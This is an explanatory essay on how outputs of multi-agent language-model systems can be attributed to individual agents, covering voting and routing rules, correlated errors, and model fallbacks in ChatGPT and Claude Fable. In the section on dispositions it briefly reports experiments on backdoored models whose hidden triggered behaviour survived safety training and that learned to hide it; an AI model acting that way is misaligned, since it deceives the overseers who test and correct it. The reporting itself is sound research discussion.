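# Attributing the output of a multi-agent language-model system to its individual agents

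## What it means to attribute an output to one agent

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which several language models (programs that produce text in reply to text), or several copies of one model, work on the same request, and a set of rules turns their work into one output. Companies use these systems for tasks such as sorting insurance claims or writing and testing code. The user usually sees a single answer. Attributing that answer to an agent means claiming that it is due to that particular component of the system. This is useful because an applicant may want to know what led to a refusal, and an engineer has to know which component to repair.

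In a small example, three agents, A, B and C, read the same application for a means-tested benefit and each answer three questions: whether the applicant is resident (p), whether her income is below the limit (q), and whether she is eligible (r). Under the law, r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| Agent | Resident (p) | Income below the limit (q) | Eligible (r) | Confidence in its answer on r |
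|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 |
| B | yes | no | no | 0.9 |
| C | no | yes | no | 0.7 |

Each row is consistent with the law. The last column gives each agent's confidence in its own answer, so B's 0.9 is its confidence that the applicant is not eligible. B and C agree about r but disagree about both facts that r depends on. But the benefit office needs one answer.

### Agents, systems and procedures

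Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. In *Position*, a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, Perrier and Bennett (2025) give a minimum that most accounts share: an agent is distinct from its environment, acts, pursues goals and responds to what happens around it. They doubt that agents built on language models reliably meet even that minimum. Attribution can use a less demanding definition, in which an agent is a language model together with its instructions, context and tools, treated as one component that turns inputs into outputs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent into four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of possible actions (calls to tools such as a search engine), a memory, and a decision function that maps the agent's past actions and observations to its next action.

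On this definition, the model alone is not the agent, so three copies of one model with three different sets of instructions are three agents. One model that drafts an answer, checks it and corrects it is still one agent. Kim and colleagues also count this as one agent, because all the reasoning happens in a single loop under a single model instance. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Taken strictly, that would make A a new agent whenever it opens a new conversation. For attribution, it is usually more convenient to hold the standing instructions and context fixed and count each new file as an input to the same agent.

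A multi-agent system consists of several agents plus the rules that connect them and produce one output. Call the agents a₁ to aₙ and the input x, so that agent i answers aᵢ(x). A procedure F takes the input and the answers and returns the output y:

y = F(x, a₁(x), …, aₙ(x))

In the benefit office, x is the applicant's file and each agent's answer is a row of the table. F might be a majority vote on r, or it might pick one agent by the type of claim and ignore the others, in which case the office need not run the others. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) separates routing, which determines which agent acts next, from orchestration, the wider structure in which those choices occur, and F stands for both.

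The equation doesn't specify which parts of a system count as agents and which belong to the procedure F. Many systems have an orchestrator, a language model that hands out subtasks and merges the results. Kim and colleagues count it as an agent and assign the rules for merging, overriding and stopping to a separate orchestration policy. Under their definition, one agent wrote all of the final text, but if the orchestrator is treated as part of F, no agent wrote it. The equation also assumes that the agents work separately, as A, B and C do. When agents exchange messages, each agent's input includes what its peers wrote, as Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make explicit in a survey of agentic reasoning, so aᵢ depends on more than x.

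Experiments can partly answer how much the rules matter. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same, and varied the models and the coordination between agents. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, average success was 0.170 when the agents worked apart and the system simply joined their outputs together. With the same models, it was 0.346, about twice as high, when an orchestrator directed agents that could also write to one another. A single agent working alone reached 0.568. Part of the gap between the two multi-agent systems must come from the messages, which change what the agents write as well as how the system combines it, so the figures do not isolate the effect of F.

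### Dispositions

A single answer is weak evidence of an agent's disposition, which is what the agent would tend to output across a range of inputs, including inputs it never receives. Because language models sample their outputs from a probability distribution, a full description of the disposition gives the probability of each possible answer to every input. B might answer "no" on income 95 times in 100 when a payslip exceeds the limit, and 60 times in 100 when the payslips are missing. The "no" in the table is one sample from B's possible answers to one input. Perrier and Bennett stress that such a sample can establish little, because the same query can produce a different answer on a second run and a slight rewording can change the result.

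The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) holds that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in those circumstances. A glass that nobody ever strikes can still be fragile. In the same way, B has a disposition about pension claims even if the office only sends it housing claims.

The standard objections to this analysis have close counterparts in multi-agent systems. Packing material masks a glass's fragility by stopping it from breaking when struck. Similarly, when A and C both answer "yes", a majority vote masks B's tendency to refuse. Something can also mimic a disposition that an object lacks. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates the sound it makes tears it apart whenever someone strikes it. A system that records every late reply as a "no" can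 likewise make an agent that merely runs out of time seem disposed to answer "no". Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break as things stand, only to break once unpacked. With agents, one can often avoid this dispute by looking at aᵢ(x) before F is applied.

That remedy does not help with what philosophers call a fink, a device that changes a disposition at the moment it is tested, such as one that makes a dead wire live when somebody touches it. Suppose the system adds "be strict about missing documents" to B's instructions whenever a file lacks a payslip. B's own output will then look strict. But the instructions are part of the agent, so the agent that answers is no longer quite the B that the office set up, and the strictness came from the procedure that added the instruction.

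An agent's dispositions remain uncertain even with full access to its own answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a correct answer may come from sound reasoning, a memorised pattern or a coincidental association, and recommends sampling behaviour across systematically varied conditions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that such sampling still does not single out one disposition. Its main evidence is a set of 2024 experiments on models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes their behaviour when a trigger appears. The backdoors could survive safety training, and one form of training could teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Measurement is still useful. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) fits a mathematical model to propensities, its word for systematic tendencies in behaviour, and reports better predictions of task performance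 than capabilities alone provide. But such estimates are most reliable for inputs similar to those already tested.

An agent's "view" on a question can mean this kind of disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the theory that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, and notes that narrow versions of the theory don't appeal to conscious experience. For attribution, it is enough that B tends to answer that the income is too high.

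### Four senses of attribution

"B refused the claim" can mean several things. It may identify the author, meaning that B wrote the refusal letter the applicant received, word for word. It may explain the decision, meaning that the system refused because B tends to read irregular earnings as income above the limit, and that it would refuse similar claims for the same reason. A statement about contribution concerns an average, such as a four-point drop in the system's accuracy over a thousand claims when the office removes B. The sentence may also assign fault, if B mistook a monthly wage for a weekly one and the applicant lost money she was entitled to.

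An output can be attributed to an agent in one of these senses but not another. An agent that only reports the result of a vote writes all of the text, but its behavior explains none of the verdicts. An agent can improve accuracy over a thousand claims without affecting the verdict on this one. Unlike explanation, fault also requires a standard of correctness, since B's disposition may fully explain a refusal that was right.

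*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), proposes that developers specify coordination separately from the agents, including which agents may message which, who or what has the authority to decide, how outputs combine, and when the process stops. They claim that an explicit specification makes it possible to attribute every output to a specific agent acting under a specific delegation. This is plausible for record-keeping, and they have in mind regulated uses where somebody must be able to show who decided what. But the claim does not carry over to authorship or explanation. Their specification allows the final answer to be decided by an aggregation rule that combines all the agents' answers into one. In one of their five reference designs, the agents forecast independently and the system averages the results,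 so forecasts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 produce 0.4, which no agent gave. Their experiment compared how well the five designs forecast on 100 prediction-market questions and did not test the claim about attribution.

### Three claims of reduction

When attribution is meant to explain an output, the dispute is over how much the explanation must cite. Possible answers are a single agent, all the agents' views on the question asked, or all their views on everything relevant together with the procedure.

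Reduction to one agent, the strongest of these claims, holds that a single agent's dispositions fully account for the output. For a given input x, this means that F(x, a₁(x), …, aₙ(x)) = aᵢ(x), and that the equality would hold whatever the other agents answered. Under a majority vote on r, the benefit system returns "no", which is also B's answer. But if C had answered "yes", the system would have returned "yes" even with B's answer unchanged, so B's dispositions do not fully account for the output.

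A more modest claim is that the system's answer on r may depend on every agent's answer on r and its confidence in that answer, but on nothing else in the table. A majority vote on r fits this description, and so does a rule that follows the most confident agent. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums it up in a slogan: "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". With the procedure held fixed, the system cannot give two files different answers on r unless some agent's answer or confidence on r also differs. A single pair of files is enough to refute the claim, if the last two columns of the table match and the system's answers on r differ.

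The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2010), argue that a rational group must violate this condition. Its judgment on one proposition must depend on the members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions ("setwise"), rather than only on their judgments on that proposition ("proposition-wise"). In the table, majorities accept p and q but a majority rejects r, which suggests why. How far the argument applies to software depends on whether anyone requires the system's answers to be consistent with one another. An office that asks only about r can take a vote on r without running into this problem.

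The weakest claim is that the output reduces to all the agents' views together with the procedure F. The output on r may then depend on F and on every cell of the table. The claim has to include F because the agents' views alone do not determine the output. On the same table, a majority vote on r returns "no", while a rule that always follows A returns "yes". With F included, the claim is nearly true by definition, though it can still fail if F uses something beyond the input and the answers, such as a coin toss to break ties.

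It is debatable whether this counts as a reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone accepts that reduction requires supervenience, but whether supervenience is sufficient depends on what one wants from a reduction. In the entry's example, the property of having both P and Q supervenes on the two properties P and Q, yet neither entails it alone. In the same way, the whole table and F together can fix an output that no single row would fix. That may satisfy someone who only doubted that the system was anything more than its agents and rules, but the applicant still has no particular agent to which she can attribute her refusal.

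## How the selection procedure determines the output

Suppose A answers "yes" on r, and B and C answer "no". Even if these answers and the agents' confidence stay fixed, the office's answer can be either "yes" or "no", depending on the rule it uses for F.

| Procedure | What settles the case | Output on r |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow A | A's answer | yes |
| Always follow B | B's answer | no |
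| Follow an agent drawn at random | The draw | yes one time in three |
| Majority vote | Two of three answer "no" | no |
| Follow the most confident agent | B, at 0.9 | no |
| Grant if any agent grants | A grants | yes |
| Grant only if all agents grant | B and C refuse | no |
| Accept the first answer with confidence of at least 0.55, asking A first | A's 0.6 is enough | yes |
| The same rule, asking C first | C's 0.7 is enough | no |

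The last two rows describe a cascade, which asks the agents one at a time and stops at the first acceptable answer. All three agents' answers pass the threshold of 0.55, so whichever agent the office asks first decides the claim. With a threshold of 0.65, A's answer would no longer pass, and the cascade would return "no" for this file in any order. Above 0.9, no answer would pass, and the office would need another rule.

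Each agent gives the same answer in every row, so the differences in the last column come entirely from F. But changing F in this way can change the output only when the agents disagree. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that four language models disagreed on 31.29% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. On the remaining questions, any rule that picks one of the models' answers gives the same output.

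Two rules can also return the same answer for different reasons. Majority voting and following the most confident agent both refuse the claim, but if C had answered "yes" with the same confidence, only majority voting would have granted it. C's answer therefore helps explain the refusal only under majority voting. Under "grant if any agent grants", A's "yes" is enough to grant the claim whatever B and C answer, so the output reduces to A in the strict sense. For a claim that A refused, the output under the same rule would depend on B and C.

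### What information the procedure uses

Choosing a fixed spokesman or drawing an agent at random uses no information about the case. A random draw also neither amplifies nor dampens the agents' tendencies, since the system's chance of answering "yes" is the average of the agents' chances.

A router chooses an agent from the input alone, before any agent has answered. For example, the office might send self-employed applicants to B and everyone else to A. The output is the chosen agent's own answer. Much of the commercial appeal of routers is that the other agents don't have to be run, but a router can't react to a bad answer.

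The remaining procedures use the answers in varying detail. *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for experiments with multi-agent discussion, lets agents vote by approving more than one answer, ranking the answers, or distributing up to 25 points among them. On a yes-or-no question, a ranking adds nothing to a plain vote, but points can change the result. If A put all 25 points on "yes" while B and C each put 13 on "no" and 12 on "yes", "yes" would win by 49 points to 26, even though two of the three agents favored "no".

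The framework also includes a judge, an agent that reads all the proposed solutions and either chooses one or writes a new one, so the output may be something none of the original agents wrote. Under a consensus rule, the agents keep discussing until enough of them agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of decision rules in legal reasoning, reports that consensus generally did better than voting with larger models and worse with smaller ones. However, consensus makes the agents revise their answers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule.

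A rule that counts every agent's answer can still depend on only one of them. Ai and colleagues show that, if agents make their errors independently, the most accurate way to combine their answers to a two-option question is to give each agent the weight ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is its accuracy. Suppose A has been right on 90% of past files and B and C on 70% each. A's weight is 2.20, and B and C have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so A wins every vote. With B and C at 70%, the output depends only on A's answer whenever A's accuracy exceeds about 84.5%, even though the system collects three answers.

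### How a learned router chooses

Developers can write a router by hand or train one on examples. *MasRouter* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a router that assembles a whole multi-agent system for each query before any agent starts work. The router converts the query into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. It uses this vector to select one of six ways of working, such as a chain of agents or a debate, and to set the number of agents, up to six, according to how difficult the query appears. It then assigns each agent one of 26 roles, taking into account the roles already assigned, and finally picks a language model for each agent from a pool of four.

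Each choice is a weighted draw. The router gives option j a score sⱼ and selects it with probability

P(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If a router of this kind in the benefit office scored B at 2, A at 1 and C at 0, it would send the file to B about 67% of the time, to A 24% and to C 9%. The same file could therefore go to a different agent on a second run.

Yue and colleagues trained the router on queries with known answers. For each query, the router assembles a system, and the system produces an answer. The reward is credit for a correct answer minus a penalty for the cost of the run. Policy gradient training then makes the router more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful, cheap runs.

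*Learning What to Retain* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) uses a newer version of this training that compares several runs of the same query. Suppose the office's router handles one file four times. Two runs reach the correct decision, at costs of 0.1 and 0.3, and two fail at the same costs. Each run gets 1 point for success or 0 for failure, minus its cost, so the scores are 0.9, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.3, with an average of 0.3. Relative to that average, the runs score +0.6, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.6. Training makes the choices in the first two runs more likely and those in the last two less likely. On an easy file where every run succeeds, only the differences in cost affect training.

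Rajib and colleagues keep the language models frozen and train only the router and the parts that manage its memory. Training the office's system this way could change its decisions on many files, even though A, B and C would answer each file as before. This is probably the clearest case of a system's outputs changing without any change in its agents' dispositions.

The effect of the router's choices depends on how much the available models differ. When Yue and colleagues replaced the trained choice of model with a random one and kept the rest of the router, accuracy fell from 75.42% to 71.08% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 95.45% to 93.36% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used only 519 problems from MATH, so chance may account for part of that drop, but choosing models at random lowered accuracy more on both benchmarks than choosing roles at random. After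 they added another model, DeepSeek-V3, the router chose it 27.19% of the time on MATH, so a developer can change which agent handles a case by adding a model to the pool.

Some newer routers make a new choice at each step of a task. The router of Rajib and colleagues picks the next role and model using the query and a filtered record of what earlier agents wrote, so it can respond to a mistake that a router using only the query would miss. *EvoRoute* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases each choice on records of similar past steps. It discards any model if another is at least as good on success, cost and speed and better on at least one of them, then makes a partly random choice among the rest. Because the records grow with every completed task, a file that would have gone to A in March might go to C in June even if nobody has changed the agents or the rule.

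### How selection changes frequencies

Best-of-n sampling takes n answers from an agent and returns the one that a selector scores highest. Suppose that 2% of B's draft letters warn the applicant that she could face prosecution, and that the selector rewards firm wording and so always prefers such a draft. With one draft per file, 2% of the letters contain the warning. With 16 independent drafts, a letter escapes it only if all 16 drafts lack it, which has probability 0.98¹⁶, or about 72.4%. The warning therefore appears in

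1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 27.6%

of letters. With 35 drafts, it appears in just over half.

B wrote every word of these letters, and its disposition is the same as before. That disposition makes the warning possible, but the warning appears almost 14 times as often because of the selector and the number of drafts. An auditor who tested B alone would measure 2%, which is correct for B but far too low for the letters that applicants receive. A selector that always avoided the warning would reduce the rate practically to zero with the same 16 drafts.

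The calculation assumes that B has a 2% chance of writing the warning on every file. If B instead always writes it on 2% of files and never on the others, the rate stays at 2% however many drafts are added. Real agents will usually fall between these two cases, so 27.6% is the most that 16 independent drafts can produce from an average rate of 2%.

Voting over repeated samples also changes frequencies, but in favor of the agent's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. When the payslips are missing, B answers "no" on income 60 times in 100. A majority vote over 15 such answers returns "no" about 79 times in 100, and a vote over 101 answers does so about 98 times. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general result that, as samples from one model accumulate, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the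 model's most common answer is correct.

### Comparing rules on the same agents

The best evidence about F comes from experiments that hold the agents' answers fixed and vary the rule. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks in which each model approved or rejected a case, such as a computer program or a factual claim. They then applied every possible threshold to the same votes, from approval by a single agent to unanimity. For each threshold, they calculated a loss by adding the share of good cases rejected to the share of bad cases accepted, weighting the second share by how much wrongful acceptance matters.

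The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with majority voting. It fell to 52.50 when Li and Hai chose the threshold to suit the weight and treated the agents' errors as independent, and to 50.77 when they took shared errors into account. They chose the thresholds on half of the cases and measured the loss on the other half, so overfitting alone does not explain the improvement, although both halves came from the same benchmarks.

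Most of the gain came from matching the rule to how serious each kind of mistake is. An office that thinks wrongful refusals are much worse than wrongful grants might have good reason to grant a claim whenever any agent does. If it uses a majority vote instead, A, B and C produce a refusal. How the office weighs the two mistakes partly explains that refusal, and this weighting is not a disposition of any of the agents.

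Ai and colleagues also compared selection rules by applying them to the same answers. They estimated each model's accuracy from how often the models agreed with one another, without using the correct answers, and weighted the votes accordingly. With the four strongest models in their study, the weighted vote scored 90.37% on MMLU, compared with 89.32% for a simple majority. On a set of questions about which of two responses people prefer, the scores were 73.66% and 72.21%. The gains are modest, partly because the models often agree. On MMLU questions where at least two models gave the same wrong answer, the weighted vote scored 24.79% and the simple majority 17.23%.

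Language-model judges can use the agents' reasoning as well as their conclusions, but they don't necessarily do better than a majority vote. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced only the final step of four existing multi-agent systems. In a system whose agents debated, majority voting averaged 56.31% over four benchmarks and an ordinary language-model judge averaged 55.87%.

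Selection procedures with similar average accuracy can differ in which cases they get right. Yang and colleagues separated the GSM8K problems that the majority answered correctly from those that the majority got wrong but at least one agent answered correctly. By definition, majority voting is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. The judge was right on 89.60% of the first group and 6.70% of the second. A model that solved the problems again from scratch was right on 76.87% of the first group and 34.65% of the second.

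Their own method merges the agents' reasoning into a tree and compares the evidence at the points where the agents diverge. It recovered 65.35% of the correct minority answers and kept 97.28% of the correct majority ones. This is a large improvement, though part of it may come from extra training to resist popular but wrong answers. The method also needs at least one agent to give the correct answer. If A is right about the applicant, a majority vote refuses her every time, while this kind of procedure has a chance of finding A's answer.

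A summarizer, which writes one answer after reading several, can also add information of its own. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the summarizer has one bit of information and two agents supply one bit each. The correct answer is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. Neither agent's bit indicates the answer by itself, but the summarizer is always right when it has both. The example is artificial, but it shows that a correct output may depend on an agent whose answers look useless on their own.

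### Correlated errors

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups choosing between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters make their errors independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Language models often make the same errors, though, partly because their developers train them on similar data. A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

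n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The study also reports that an obvious remedy, giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, did not work.

Different models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify the relation between two sentences, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation with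 independent voters predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

The best single model scored 71.8% on that test, so the panel added almost nothing. On two further datasets, the best model beat the panel. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That objection applies less to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

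An office with correct answers for a sample of its files could find the best model and use it alone, but without those answers it cannot be sure which model is best. The weighted vote of Ai and colleagues, which needs no correct answers, did slightly better than the best of the four models on two of their three datasets and worse on the third, MMLU. Voting also works better when wrong answers are scattered. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that on an open-ended problem the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, because the mistaken agents may all give different answers. A yes-or-no question such as r has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken votes go to it.

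Li and Hai calculated how far a majority can improve on one agent as the number of agents grows without limit. If each agent is right with probability p, above one half, and their errors have a correlation ρ above zero, the remaining error rate is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their ρ measures correlation between underlying scores rather than between the errors themselves, so it is not directly comparable with Kohli's. For pairs of openly available models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. At that value, agents that are each right 80% of the time still produce a wrong majority about 14% of the time, however many of them vote. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote over three of them improved the loss by only 0.001 on average.

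Agreement between B and C is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if both run on the same model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a rule which wrongly assumes independence can reach the opposite verdict from the best possible rule, even when it has every judge's correct accuracy. The paper also gives an example in which each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the truth is, so no single vote is informative. But the judges tend to vote alike when the true answer is "yes" and split about evenly when it is "no", so a rule that measures their agreement becomes almost perfectly accurate as the number of judges grows. Its correct verdicts come from the pattern of votes across the judges and can't be explained by any one judge's tendency to vote "yes" or "no".

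## When a routed answer belongs to the agent that wrote it

A vote draws on several agents, but a router sends each input to only one. Suppose the benefit office sends a self-employed applicant's file to B, and B refuses the claim. A and C never see the file. The argument for attributing the refusal to B has four premises:

1. B wrote the whole output.
2. B received the applicant's file unaltered.
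3. B would have given the same answer alone.
4. The router added nothing to the content.

If all four premises are true, the refusal manifests B's disposition, just as a glass's breaking manifests its fragility. The premise that B wrote the letter establishes only authorship. The others rule out other explanations for the refusal, such as an edited file or an extra instruction that pushed B towards refusing.

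### How ChatGPT and Claude Fable select a model

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, consisted of several models and a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, answered the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models answered instead.

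In September, OpenAI also began to use the router for safety. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Users reacted strongly, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reposted by the software developer Willison (2025). He explained that the switch applied to single messages and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to an improved version of its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead.

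OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and ChatGPT now leaves more of the choice to the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that lets paying users set how much the system thinks. When they select GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol answers at every level below Pro, and GPT-6 Astra answers at Pro. Moving the slider from Instant to High therefore changes the effort but not which model writes the answer. OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement in August (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT may still switch to another model when a user reaches a limit. The GPT-6 guide doesn't mention sensitive conversations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still reroutes them.

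Anthropic uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to screen Claude Fable for dangerous uses of biology and cybersecurity, among other things. If a classifier flags a request, a fallback can hand it to a model from Anthropic's Opus family, which answers in Fable's place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that, for the current version, most of the company's apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the app displays a notice, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and stays on Opus until the user switches back. Developers who reach Fable through the API, the interface for other software, get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

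### One author and one input

When ChatGPT switched models from message to message, a single model still wrote each reply, but more than one could contribute to a conversation. For example, a user might ask about a housing form, mention a recent bereavement, and then return to the form. Under Turley's description, one model could write the reply about the bereavement and another could write the two about the form.

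When a classifier stops Fable halfway through an answer and the Opus model takes over, the reply can have one author or two, depending on how the developer chose to receive it. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes both cases. If the application displays text as the model writes it, the words already on the screen stay there and the Opus model continues from them. If the application waits for the finished answer, the API leaves out Fable's unfinished text and the Opus model starts again without seeing it.

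*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described these interrupted answers on the day of the launch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a later article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, which is wrong for these answers.

A model that continues another model's answer also receives an altered input. Suppose a classifier stops Fable after it has written "You qualify for an extension because". The Opus model receives the applicant's question and these words, so it may well give a reason for an extension, even if it would have refused one given only the question. It doesn't receive Fable's private reasoning, because the API passes on only the text.

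Even when Opus writes the whole answer, its input and settings can differ in smaller ways from Fable's. In a long conversation, Opus receives Fable's earlier replies, but the API removes Fable 5.1's stored reasoning, which Opus models cannot read. The developer may also have set a different length limit or amount of thinking for the fallback. The premises about authorship and input hold best when a classifier flags the first message of a conversation before Fable has written anything, and the API runs the same request on Opus with the same settings.

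### What the agent would have done alone

Because language models sample their answers, the third premise can require only that the agent, working alone, would have given each possible answer with the same probability as it did in the system. A router that only forwards the file to B meets this requirement because it doesn't change B's probabilities.

In a conversation, "alone" could also mean that the agent had handled every message from the start, in which case its earlier replies and the user's questions might have been different. After a fallback, Anthropic's API usually keeps sending later messages in the conversation to the same Opus model for about an hour, without trying Fable first. Opus is the sole author of those replies, and it would tend to give them again if it received the same transcript. But the transcript may contain Fable's earlier replies, and Opus is answering only because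 an earlier message, possibly several turns back, triggered the fallback.

With logs, it is easier to establish which agent wrote an answer than what would have happened without the router. The API marks a switch within a response but doesn't mark later messages that go straight to Opus, so a developer has to check the usage record, which lists each model that ran. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics grouped by the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback answers. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, records which model produced each generation (UK AISI, *Fallbacks*). To test what B would have done alone, the office would have to send B the same input many times without the router and compare how often it gave each answer.

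### What the router contributes

A router that writes none of the answer may still select an agent because of what that agent tends to write. OpenAI, for example, justified sending users in distress to reasoning models by saying that these models had applied safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. A careful reply to such a user depends both on whether the router detects distress and on the reasoning model's tendency to reply carefully.

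Whether B or the router explains the reply depends on the comparison behind the question. If the applicant asks why B refused her claim when it grants others, the explanation is how B reads irregular earnings. If she asks why her employed neighbor, with the same income, received the benefit, the explanation may be that the router sent his file to A. For the file in the original table, A answers "yes" and B answers "no", so the choice between them determines the result.

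A routed answer passes the strict test for reduction to one agent, because the system never uses the other agents' answers. But the test takes the router's choice as given. Agent B's disposition explains why the system refused the claim once the router had chosen B, but not why the router chose B.

In Anthropic's apps, that choice may depend on something the user never typed, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, attached files and search results. If the benefit office used a similar check, a technical term in an attached medical report could send the file to a different agent and reverse the decision, even if the agent that answered ignored the report.

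Developers can also move a choice from the router into the agent. In GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, the Instant model could decide when to reason before replying. A separate setting, Auto, still routed requests between the Instant and Thinking models, as Willison noted. A user might see a slower, more careful reply in either case, but Instant's choice to reason is part of its own disposition, while the choice to send a message to Thinking belongs to the selection procedure.

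### Whose score is a blended score?

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, evaluators had to decide how to handle questions that its classifiers flagged. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on an index of ten benchmarks, let Opus 4.8 answer them and counted its answers towards Fable 5's score. The combination took first place with 64.9. Opus answered in roughly 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. Anthropic had reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session is not the same unit as a benchmark task and ordinary users probably ask fewer advanced science questions.

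On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, the blended score was 53%, with 9% of questions falling back to Opus. Fable 5's accuracy on the other 91% was therefore between about 48%, if Opus got every fallback question right, and 58%, if Opus got them all wrong. The blended score comes mostly from Fable but only approximates its accuracy.

The evaluation company Vals AI also ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, as its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains. It published a second set of scores that counted every refusal by Fable as a failure. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so about four in ten of the correct answers behind the higher GPQA Diamond score came with Opus's help.

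The higher GPQA score therefore belongs to the combination, and is what a user with fallback switched on can expect. The lower score belongs to Fable together with its classifiers, and is closer to what a developer gets without a fallback. Neither score measures the underlying model, because neither includes the model's own answers to the questions that the classifiers blocked.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a further score. A fallback assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The published percentages correspond to 60 successes when assisted tasks count normally and 28 when they count as failures.

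| Score | Tasks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 22.90% | 60 of 262 | Fable 5.1 with its classifiers and two Opus models as fallbacks |
| 10.69% | 28 of 262 | Fable 5.1 with its classifiers, when fallback-assisted tasks count as failures |
| 41.8% | 28 of 67 | Fable 5.1 on the tasks it handled without a fallback |

The 41.8% figure reflects only Fable's work, but the 67 tasks were not a random sample. If the tasks that triggered the classifiers were also harder, the figure overstates how well Fable would have done on the whole set.

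One way to reduce this problem is to compare other models on the same unflagged tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, includes such a comparison. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This comparison is fairer, but it applies only to the kinds of task that Fable's classifiers let through.

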